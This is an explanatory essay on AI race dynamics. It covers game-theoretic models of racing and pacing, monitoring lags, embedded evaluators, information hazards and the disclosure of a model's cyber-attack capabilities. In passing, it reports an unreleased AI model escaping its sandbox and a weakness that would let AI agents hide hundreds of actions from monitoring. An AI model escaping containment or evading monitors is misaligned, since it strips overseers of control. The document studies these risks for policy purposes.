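The cause of an incident can be hard to establish. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes how Anthropic first reported a group of incidents from outside evaluations of its models. In July the company called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs a model during a test. This assessment relied partly on the models' own statements that they were in a simulation. In September the company concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. Nobody disputed which models were responsible, only why they had acted as they did. Since the developer itself changed its explanation within weeks, rivals with less access to the evidence had good reason to be unsure.

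A rival may also accept that another developer's model is misaligned but assume that its own is not. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues against this. It treats severe misalignment in any leading model as evidence about how hard alignment is in general, since causes such as badly specified rewards are not unique to one company's training methods. It asks developers to explain why they do not expect the same problem in their own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious, calling it unclear whether present failures foreshadow more harmful behaviour.

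Small differences in how laboratories interpret an incident can decide whether they stop racing. In the earlier example, the laboratories are racing and think *p* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.7. An incident will let them pace only if it raises their average estimate from 0.45 to at least 0.5. To raise it that far, they must think such an incident at least 1.5 times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy. If they think it twice as likely, their estimate rises to 0.53 and they can pace, but if they think it 1.25 times as likely, the estimate rises only to 0.48 and they keep racing.

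Both laboratories have to be convinced of the danger for either to hold back. If one puts the probability of disaster at 0.53 and the other at 0.48, the second races, and the first then does better by racing too, even though it believes a disaster is more likely than not.

Rivals also have reason to doubt each other's warnings. Suppose one laboratory alone learns whether *p* is 0.3 or 0.8. It wants its rival to pace either way, at 0.8 so that both can be safe and at 0.3 so that it can race alone and expect 0.7. It would therefore announce that alignment was hard whatever it had found, and a rival that understood this would learn nothing from the announcement. Fudenberg and Koh mention a related suspicion among critics of pacing, that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already in the lead.

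Good news about alignment is also hard to trust, because a company that wants to resume training benefits from saying it has solved its problems. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. AI agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes.

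## Being able to see what rivals are doing

A laboratory may know how far behind its rival is and also be able to see whether the rival is speeding up. Neither laboratory can immediately change the gap, but the rival chooses whether to speed up, knowing that others will see and may respond. In the race models where public knowledge of capabilities can raise the risk of disaster, each team chooses only once, so no team can respond to what another does. In a longer race, rivals that can watch each other may be able to hold back when they otherwise could not.

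In the two-laboratory game, being able to see what a rival is doing can deter racing. Suppose racing brings a 0.3 risk of disaster. A laboratory gets 0.5 if both pace and expects 0.7 if it races alone, so mutual pacing is not an equilibrium if neither can see what the other is doing. If the rival notices in time and races as well, the first laboratory's expected payoff falls to 0.35. The first laboratory therefore does better to keep pacing if the chance that the rival notices is above about 57%. The rival's threat to race is credible because racing is its best reply to racing.

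This also changes the value of news about alignment. When the risk was equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.8, publishing the true value did harm because the laboratories started racing whenever it was 0.3. If they could watch each other well enough, they could keep pacing at 0.3 too, and publishing the value need not do harm.

### The lead a firm can build in secret

Rivals usually see an AI model only when its developer releases it, which may be months after the developer started using it internally. This monitoring lag gives a developer time to break an agreement before anyone can respond. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds such a lag to a model in which two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at speed *g*. Each firm releases a new system after a time *L*. Until then, the system earns nothing, endangers nobody, and is hidden from the rival.

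Suppose both firms have been pacing at speed *g*, and each will race from then on if it sees the other go faster. One firm secretly starts racing at speed 1. For a time *L*, its rival sees only systems that date from before the change, so it keeps pacing. The cheating firm advances by *L* in that time and its rival by *gL*, which gives the cheating firm a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). With a lag of six months and a *g* of 0.6, the lead equals 2.4 months of full-speed progress. The rival then starts racing too, but at the same speed, so it never closes the gap.

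To find out whether cheating pays, Fudenberg and Koh compare its value with that of pacing forever. If the hazard is a constant *λ* whenever released systems are above the safety threshold, the value of cheating simplifies to

$$B(L)=\frac{1-e^{-aL}}{a}+\frac{e^{-aL}}{b},\qquad a=r-\alpha+\beta g+\lambda,\quad b=r-\alpha+\beta+\lambda$$

where *r* is the discount rate, and *α* and *β* measure how strongly a firm's profits depend on its own and its rival's capability. The first term is the profit the cheat makes while its rival is still pacing, and the second is its profit once both race. With the values used earlier (*α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5) and a hazard of 0.8, pacing is worth 0.40. Cheating is worth 0.36 if the rival sees it at once, and almost 0.43 if the rival takes very long to notice. The two are equal at a lag of about 0.35 units of time, in which a firm racing against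 a stationary rival would double its profits.

The longest lag at which the firms can sustain pacing depends on the hazard:

| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None: the firms race even if they see each other at once |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

When the hazard is low, firms do better racing together than pacing, so the threat that a rival will race in response deters neither of them. When the hazard is high, racing is not worth the danger even if the rival never responds, so each firm can pace without watching the other. Monitoring matters when the hazard is intermediate. A shorter lag in observing a rival can then benefit both firms, and Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress.

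Faster safety research also makes long lags easier to tolerate. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the longest tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.6 rises from 0.09 to 0.28, because a cheat gains less ground in the same time and pacing gives up less growth. But racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

The OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox in 2026 was unreleased, which counts against the assumption that unreleased systems are harmless. If internal systems are dangerous too, racing in secret is less attractive to a firm, but it exposes everyone else to a danger they cannot yet see. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the gap between internal and public systems with a May 2026 report by the evaluation organisation METR on its pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents that developers use internally.

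Holding back releases without slowing research would widen that gap. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who leads a rival developer, responded to calls for pacing by saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In the model, a wider gap would make an agreement harder to sustain. If the gap grew from six months to a year, a developer that cheated could build a hidden lead of 4.8 months instead of 2.4.

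### How far firms go when they can see each other stop

Even when rivals can monitor each other perfectly, they are less careful than they would jointly like to be. In Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Racing to Ruin*, each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good. Only further development creates danger, so the risk ends once both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the more advanced firm's final level of development always falls between two limits.

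The upper limit is the point where a firm would stop if its rival stopped there too. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and also stop, because going further alone is no longer worth the risk. The lower limit is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. In both cases, a firm keeps going as long as its own progress raises its profits at a faster rate than the hazard of losing them.

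In one of the paper's examples, each firm earns a share of a prize, and its own progress increases both the prize and its share. With the example's values, the lower limit is 1.9 units of progress and the upper limit is 3.5. If the two firms could commit to a common stopping point, they would choose 1.0, because progress by both increases the prize without changing either firm's share. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, seeing each other's progress makes both firms stop, but only at 3.5, which is much too late for their own good.

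If news of a stop arrives late, the rival keeps advancing in the meantime, so the firm that stopped first falls behind and the danger continues. In an example with a constant hazard of 1, racing until a disaster becomes an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than 15 units of time. With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Such long delays don't prevent stopping because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever, so a firm gains by stopping first even if its rival has only about a 6% chance of hearing of it before a disaster.

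Even when monitoring is fast enough to rule out endless racing, each firm would prefer to stop second and gain some ground while its rival stands still. Both may hold out for a while, so the race can go past the upper limit. Fudenberg and Koh show that when firms learn of each other's actions quickly, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay in learning of them.

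### When faster monitoring makes things worse

Faster news about a rival's actions does not always help if each firm suspects that the other will never stop racing. Firms that are willing to stop can do so in two ways. One can stop first and hope that the other will notice and follow, which becomes more attractive as news travels faster. Or both can stop at the same moment, without waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Faster news undermines this second kind of agreement because a firm then loses less by racing until it has that proof.

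In the example with a hazard of 1, suppose each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If both are in fact willing, the possible outcomes are:

| Average delay before news of a stop | What two willing firms can do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 | Stop together at once, or race until a disaster |
| 0.56 to 2.3 | Only race until a disaster |
| Less than 0.56 | One can stop first and the other follow |

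Cutting the average delay from 3 to 1 would therefore remove the firms' only chance of stopping, and cutting it further to 0.5 would give them a chance again. In this example, faster news can cause this harm only when each firm thinks the probability that its rival is willing to stop is between about 7% and 12%. The result proves that better monitoring can backfire, but it is not evidence that this is common.

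More trust is also more effective than faster news. At 8% trust, even instant news only caps the chance of two willing firms racing to disaster at 30%. At 50% trust, the cap is about 0.2%.

Real pauses are easier to undo than those in the model, as OpenAI's return to training in October 2026 showed. A firm that can start again risks less by stopping first. Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat of resuming could support earlier stops than their model allows, but could also sustain races beyond the upper limit.

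### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Fudenberg and Koh quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying in January 2026 that he would prefer a joint slowdown but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed a way to make such an agreement easier to check. Each leading developer would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to pace development, and compares it to bank supervisors working inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with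 authoritarian states.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In October, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but can demand the removal of details in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

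OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will examine, among other things, whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's own alignment tests miss anything. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that the agreements fall far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

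Employees may be the first to notice that a company has quietly changed its plans, so it matters what Apollo can publish from its conversations with OpenAI staff. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

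These arrangements are better suited to checking whether a developer is careful than whether it is speeding up. None of the assessments OpenAI has announced regularly measures how fast its capabilities are growing. For rivals, the monitoring lag also lasts until an evaluator publishes its findings, however early the evaluator knew. If evaluators reported a breach after one month instead of six, the hidden lead in the earlier example would fall from 2.4 months of progress to about 12 days. A report that took six months would not shorten the lag, however thorough it was.

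Regular figures on capability would be more useful for this purpose. OpenAI has since released data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, has changed over time. If such figures covered unreleased models and appeared every month, rivals could see a change of pace soon after it happened. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Regulators would need a way to measure the speed of progress to enforce those limits.

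### Verification between states

States are less likely than companies to let outsiders work inside their laboratories, so they would have to rely more on what they can observe from a distance. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, draws a discouraging lesson from arms control, where treaties limited what other states could detect. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other states could not detect them from a distance. The later SALT agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. Amodei's September essay offers SALT as a model for limiting recursive self-improvement, but from outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same as one where a model is answering users' questions.

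This objection is strongest against limits on the speed of research. A large data centre needs buildings, chips and electricity, so a limit on its size would be easier to check. But a state could respect that limit and still speed up its research by finding better methods. According to the article, Amodei himself concedes that companies might get around limits on inputs.

If states cannot see each other's conduct until a system is in use, the lag is long. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they could then sustain pacing only if the hazard were in or near the high region. The incident-reporting hotline that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 may still help, because accident reports can persuade both sides that the danger is serious, even though they do not show whether either side is speeding up.

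### What else the observers learn

An evaluator who can tell whether a laboratory is speeding up can usually also tell how it works and how far it has got. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally withholds its models' architecture from METR's team for fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies. This concern applies to METR, which now also assesses OpenAI. Anthropic's agreement also keeps the team's work from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. These barriers protect secrets but make it harder for METR to compare how fast the two companies are moving.

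A state could also use what it knows about a rival's AI development to plan an attack. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Such a threat requires each side to know where the other trains its systems and to notice a breach. But inspections that locate the most important data centres also identify the best targets, so a state that fears an unprovoked attack has reason to refuse them.

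Monitoring can also reveal a narrow lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with capabilities of 1.9 and 1.7, public knowledge of the gap raised the risk of disaster from 5% to 80%. An evaluator could avoid this by reporting only whether each laboratory is keeping to an agreed speed. The gap between two laboratories moving at the same speed stays the same, so the report would not reveal its size. This would be harder if the agreement let a laggard catch up, as it does in the version of Fudenberg and Koh's model without a lag. The evaluator would then need to know which laboratory was behind, and allowing it to go faster would reveal its position to everyone else.

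The two kinds of model reach different conclusions about transparency partly because they describe different stages of a race. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the race has no end except disaster, so a firm that cheats always faces its rival's response. Armstrong and colleagues describe a final sprint that ends before anyone can respond. If a hidden lead of 2.4 months were enough to win, a rival that took six months to notice the cheating would be too late to deter it. Monitoring is therefore most useful while there is still time to respond. Evaluators who start work only when the finish seems close may reveal a narrow lead without preventing the sprint.

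## Publishing findings about hazardous capabilities

A developer or an outside evaluator may discover that a model can help cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks. Publishing the finding shows defenders what to fix and regulators what may need rules, but it also shows attackers what is possible and rival developers what they could build. Which group gains most depends largely on how much detail the publication contains.

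### Four levels of detail

A publication can reveal that a capability exists, how strong it is, or how someone obtained it. It can also release a working artefact, such as an attack program, a virus sample or a model's weights (the numbers needed to run the model).

| Detail published | Defenders | Regulators | Attackers | Rival developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | Can start to prepare | Have a reason to investigate | Know where to look | Know that the goal is achievable |
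| How strong it is | Can judge how urgent the threat is | Can set thresholds for safeguards | Can judge whether it is worth pursuing | Have a score to beat |
| How someone obtained it | Can test their own systems | Can ask experts to check the claim | Can repeat the work if they have the skill | Can copy the method |
| The working artefact | Can test fixes against it | Can examine it directly | Can cause harm with little skill | Can study it and build on it |

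Regulators get most of what they need from the first two levels. To decide whether a model needs safeguards, they need to know how often it completes an attack, but not the steps it takes. Defenders often need more, since a software company cannot repair a flaw without knowing where it is. Unskilled attackers gain most from the artefact. A skilled rival may gain a lot from the first level alone, because it can work out the rest once it knows the effort is likely to succeed. Withholding methods therefore protects better against unskilled attackers than against rivals who want to catch up.

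### How true information can do harm

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) introduced the usual term for this kind of risk, "information hazard", which he defines as the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, from idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details. For example, merely showing that a nuclear bomb was possible made it more likely that others would succeed in building one.

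Information can be dangerous even if it is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and must search for the most effective ones. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk of making that search easier by pointing to an especially effective option. Defenders' discussions therefore become more useful to an attacker as they focus more closely on the worst vulnerabilities.

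Biosecurity writers often cite a 1999 memo as an example of a warning giving an attacker an idea. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in it that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when its enemies drew attention to them by repeatedly expressing concern that they were easy to make. The memo is good evidence that this can happen, but we can't infer much from it about how often, since groups that ignored the same warnings had no reason to write about them. Al-Qaeda's interest does not seem to have produced a usable biological weapon.

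Secrecy can draw attention too, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Bostrom also distinguishes enemy hazards, which strengthen someone who may want to harm us, from competitiveness hazards, which strengthen a competitor who need not wish us any harm. A single finding about an AI model can create both.

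Bostrom also explains how a leader can lose by innovating quickly. Suppose a country can keep its weapons secret for only about one generation. It will stay one generation ahead whether it develops a new generation every year or every two. But after six years at the faster pace, its enemy will have the fifth new generation instead of the second, so a war could be far more destructive. If a leading AI developer's results leaked in the same way, innovating faster would bring hazardous capabilities to its rivals sooner without lengthening its lead.

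Bostrom still does not recommend secrecy in general. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of knowledge are so large, and he warns that restrictions have often served insiders. He also suggests that the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness may itself be an information hazard, since exceptions could weaken fragile norms of truthfulness.

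### Why software flaws are an unusual case

Computer security researchers have long published the flaws they find, usually after warning the company that can fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether the same practice suits AI. They compare how much a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology with how much it helps those trying to prevent misuse.

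An attacker gains from a publication only if he can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore expect publication to help moderately skilled attackers most. Suppose 5 hostile groups could discover a method themselves, another 40 could use it if they read about it, and 500 could do neither. Publishing the method raises the number of groups that can use it from 5 to 45. Publishing a tool that needs no skill could raise the number to 545.

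Publication helps defenders only if a solution exists, enough people work on finding it, and it is easy to distribute. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers can also find many of these flaws themselves, so publication helps them less.

In other fields, defenders may be less able to use a published finding. If someone publishes a way to make a virus more dangerous, defenders may be unable to develop a vaccine, as is still the case for HIV. The design of a uranium centrifuge helps people build a bomb but not a shelter. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. He knew of no simple and completely effective remedy except giving up master keys, which would have meant changing locks all over the world.

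Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that AI often resembles these fields more than it resembles software. Many misuses exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Detection is imperfect because attackers can train their systems to evade detectors, and screening every phone call would be expensive and intrusive. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will, on balance, make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

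That conclusion concerns only deliberate misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe set aside the wider benefits of open science and risks such as military instability, so their comparison does not cover how rival developers will react. But they do address an argument that matters in any race, which is that if one group does not publish a finding, another soon will. They reject this as a reason to publish, and ask researchers to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. Otherwise every laboratory could publish because it expected the others to, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.

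### Bird flu and GPT-2

Scientists and officials disagreed over how much detail to publish about bird flu experiments. In 2011, two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, produced versions of the H5N1 virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions (the first level of detail) but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work (the third level).

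The compromise failed partly because nobody had a practical way to give the missing details only to the scientists and health agencies that needed them. Supporters of publication argued that health agencies could use the results to recognise dangerous strains in birds. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication. In March the American board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its position, supporting publication of Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both had appeared by the end of June, and by then the dispute had made the research far more famous than ordinary journal publication would have.

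The finding also prompted leading flu researchers to jointly suspend such experiments in January 2012. They agreed to 60 days, but the suspension lasted a year. Their field was small and depended on public funders, so it was much easier to coordinate than competing AI companies would be.

OpenAI borrowed its approach from computer security when it announced the text generator GPT-2 in February 2019. It described the model but initially withheld the weights of the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and then released them in stages. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that two master's students at Brown University reproduced a version of the model to show that the delay was futile. Their success showed that capable outsiders could reproduce the model within months, but not that every potential attacker could. OpenAI published the full model that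 November. GPT-2 was very weak by today's standards, and the episode matters mainly as an early attempt to control the timing of a release.

### Giving defenders a head start

In the July 2026 preprint *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues model the timing of a release by a laboratory whose new AI system can help both repair and exploit software flaws. The laboratory can release the system to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders some weeks before attackers can get it.

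A defender and an attacker then compete over the same flaws for 48 weeks, each attempting one step per week. The defender must find a flaw, then write, test and release a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install everywhere. The attacker must either find the flaw and develop an exploit, or work backwards from the released patch. After that, the attacker does damage every week in proportion to the share of systems still unpatched. Each side's chance of completing a step depends on which AI model it has.

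If a step succeeds with probability *κ* each week, it takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. The estimates that Landolt and colleagues use for each model therefore give the following average times for a single flaw, leaving out attackers who learn from the patch:

| Who has which model | Attacker is ready after | Defender releases a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
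| Both have Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Better models speed up attackers and defenders, but not users who are slow to install patches. Landolt and colleagues find that moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks by about a quarter and leaves the defender's losses almost unchanged. They attribute this to the defender's longer sequence of steps. By their own estimates, though, the defender was still faster than the attacker with GPT-4o, and newer models improved the attacker's steps more than the defender's.

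An early release to defenders reverses the order again. When the attacker and defender compete over two flaws, the best head start in the model is 24 weeks. Compared with a public release, it lowers the frequency of attacks by about a fifth and reduces the defender's losses by 3.5 units, where one unit is the damage from a week's attack on an unpatched flaw. The laboratory loses 1.2 units from the delay. Withholding the system from everyone does not have the same benefit, because it leaves both sides with the previous system.

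How long the head start should be is much less certain than whether there should be one. Landolt and colleagues had no data on what a delay costs a laboratory, so they chose 0.05 units a week, from the range in which the decision is not trivial. Five copies of GPT-5.1, playing security experts, estimated what each model can do from test results. When Landolt and colleagues varied these estimates at random, some head start was still best in 80% to 95% of cases. With a single flaw, however, the best length for Mythos Preview was typically 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues also assume that the laboratory counts all of the defender's losses as its own, and a laboratory that cared less about them would release sooner.

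Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories out of their model and defer it to future work. Competition could greatly shorten the head start. If a rival released an equally capable system after nine weeks, attackers could use that system instead, and further delay would cost the first laboratory money without protecting anybody. A laboratory that expected this might not wait even nine weeks, since its customers could leave in the meantime.

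### What Anthropic and the British government disclosed about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that one of the company's main reasons for restricting access was the model's ability to turn software flaws into complete attacks, which concerned the company more than the model's skill at finding flaws.

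Anthropic disclosed that the capability existed but withheld most of the technical details. It said that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also published a system card, a long report of test results, for the model, which most readers could not use. It gave technical details only for some flaws that already had patches. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and Anthropic argued that describing them would be irresponsible.

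Anthropic published hash commitments for findings it could not yet describe. A hash is a short code computed from a document. The code does not reveal the contents, but once the company releases the document, anyone can check that it gives the same code. A developer can therefore prove later that it had a finding on a certain date, without telling attackers what the finding was, though outsiders cannot judge the finding until the document is released.

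The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could do before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

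AISI also reported that the simulated network had no staff defending it and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. It therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. It advised organisations to install security updates promptly, control access and keep thorough logs. Defenders could follow this advice without knowing how the model carried out its attacks. The finding that the model could attack weak networks was of limited use to attackers as long as they could not get the model.

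Independent testing mattered because a company can profit from exaggerating how powerful its model is. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that governments wanted independent verification of Anthropic's claims and that AISI had received early access. AISI had used the same tests since 2023, so it could compare the model with earlier ones. A government that had only Anthropic's announcement would have found it much harder to tell a real advance from marketing.

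Rivals' reactions are harder to establish. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, rival AI laboratories joined Project Glasswing, so the finding led to some cooperation on defence. OpenAI still released GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests and that its launch did not cause a catastrophe. GPT-5.5 was released within about two months of Anthropic's announcement, too soon for the announcement to have influenced much of its development.

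No catastrophe followed, as the sceptics say, but this is weak evidence that the capability was harmless. OpenAI's safeguards may have stopped attackers from using it, or defenders may have repaired important flaws in time. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla had used early access to Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. The launch of GPT-5.5 does show how little control one developer has over the length of a head start. This one lasted two months, far less than the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues recommend based on their model.

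*Coordinated Pausing* proposes instead that all leading developers pause certain work whenever one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous capability, and resume once they have analysed it and taken adequate precautions. This would stop rivals from treating the finding as a target. But if a discovery would halt a developer's own work, that developer would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, or not to report them.

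Finding flaws faster also does not guarantee that anyone will repair them faster. About a month into the programme, Anthropic and some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, faster than people could check, report and repair them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. The usual practice of publishing a flaw after 90 days assumes that the software's owner can fix it by then. If a backlog prevents this, the deadline begins to favour attackers, and the conditions that made publication unusually safe in software no longer fully hold.

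In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced wider access for security teams to the successor model and a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. Such access can help more defenders, but each new user could also leak or misuse it.

### The case for publishing capability results

Some people in AI safety have argued against publishing even test scores, because impressive scores could attract investment and speed up the race. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped start the evaluation team that later became METR, disagrees in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He argues for sharing test tasks, results, and descriptions of what models do well and badly, even if this reveals small improvements in how to build AI agents.

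Christiano thinks the greatest danger is surprise. Developers who underestimate their models will protect them poorly and may wrongly assume that a model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments respond mainly to evidence of what AI can do. The people who push progress fastest already work with the models every day, so they learn the least from published results. Christiano's "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress.

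Part of the reason is that Christiano thinks faster progress does unusually little harm. He estimates that speeding up AI by one day now, through better agents, would slow it by half a day later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. A day later on is worth perhaps twice as much to him as a day now, because systems will be more dangerous and more people will be working on the risks, so the gain cancels the loss. If the later slowdown were only a fifth of a day, there would be a net loss worth 0.6 of a day now. Christiano accepts a wide range of estimates for the slowdown, from nothing to 0.9 of a day.

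Later events support his claim that even specialists underestimate progress. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend as well. Without regular tests, officials would have had little reason to revise the first estimate. These events support only one side of his comparison, because they don't show how much the published results sped up development.

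Christiano was also not very worried about helping developers improve agents, because he expected agents to work through steps that people could understand. A critic commenting on his essay predicted that developers would instead train agents directly on long, complicated tasks, which would make their reasoning harder to check. Such training has since become common, so this part of his argument now looks weaker. But as another reader noted, one can reject it and still accept that understanding capabilities is valuable.

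Other readers worried about the evaluations themselves. An evaluator has to get the best performance out of a model to find out what it can do, and might discover a method that makes models much stronger. Publishing that method would help every developer. One commenter suggested asking whether someone would soon have tried the same thing anyway, but acknowledged that evaluators often cannot know this in advance. The evaluation team was more cautious than Christiano wanted, and its first report left out transcripts and details of its agents.

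Laboratories might also compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous capabilities, to prove that their model is the strongest. To prevent this, one reader proposed publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. The team had already done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task.

Such a report would still tell regulators how strong the best models are, but it would only partly hide the state of the race. A laboratory that knows its own score can see how far it is behind the best one, while the leader learns only that nobody has beaten it. Suppose that in the earlier race, between teams with capabilities of 1.9 and 1.7 and an enmity of 1, only the weaker team learns the other's capability. If the leader keeps its safety at 0.95, as it would when each team knows only its own capability, the weaker team can overtake it by setting its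 own safety just below 0.75. The risk of disaster is then 25%, compared with 5% if neither team sees the other's capability and 80% if both do.

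## Sharing safety methods and capability results with rivals

A developer can also publish something that rivals can use directly, such as a training method that makes models more honest or a design that makes them more capable. A safety method lowers the risk at any given speed for everyone who adopts it, unlike news about how hard alignment is, which changes only what rivals believe about the risk. But developers who adopt the method may respond by going faster, which researchers call risk compensation.

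### When a cheaper safety method raises the risk

Suppose a method cuts the risk of disaster at every speed by a fraction *c*, and developers respond by moving to a speed that is *m* times as risky. The total risk rises if

$$(1-c)\,m>1$$

In the two-laboratory game, pacing carried no risk. Suppose instead that the risk of disaster is 10% if both laboratories pace and 60% if either races. Each laboratory's expected payoff is 0.45 if both pace and 0.40 if it races alone, so mutual pacing is an equilibrium, and we again assume that they choose it. A shared method cuts both risks by a third, to about 7% and 40%. The expected payoff is now 0.60 from racing alone and only 0.47 from pacing together, so both race. The risk of disaster rises from 10% to 40%, the fourfold increase that the formula gives when *c* is 1/3 and *m* is 6, and each laboratory's expected payoff falls to 0.30.

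A much weaker or much stronger method would have reduced the risk. If it had cut the risks by less than about 9%, the laboratories would have kept pacing. If it had cut them by more than about 83%, racing with it would have been safer than pacing without it. The original method would also have lowered the risk, from 60% to 40%, if the laboratories had distrusted each other and raced from the start.

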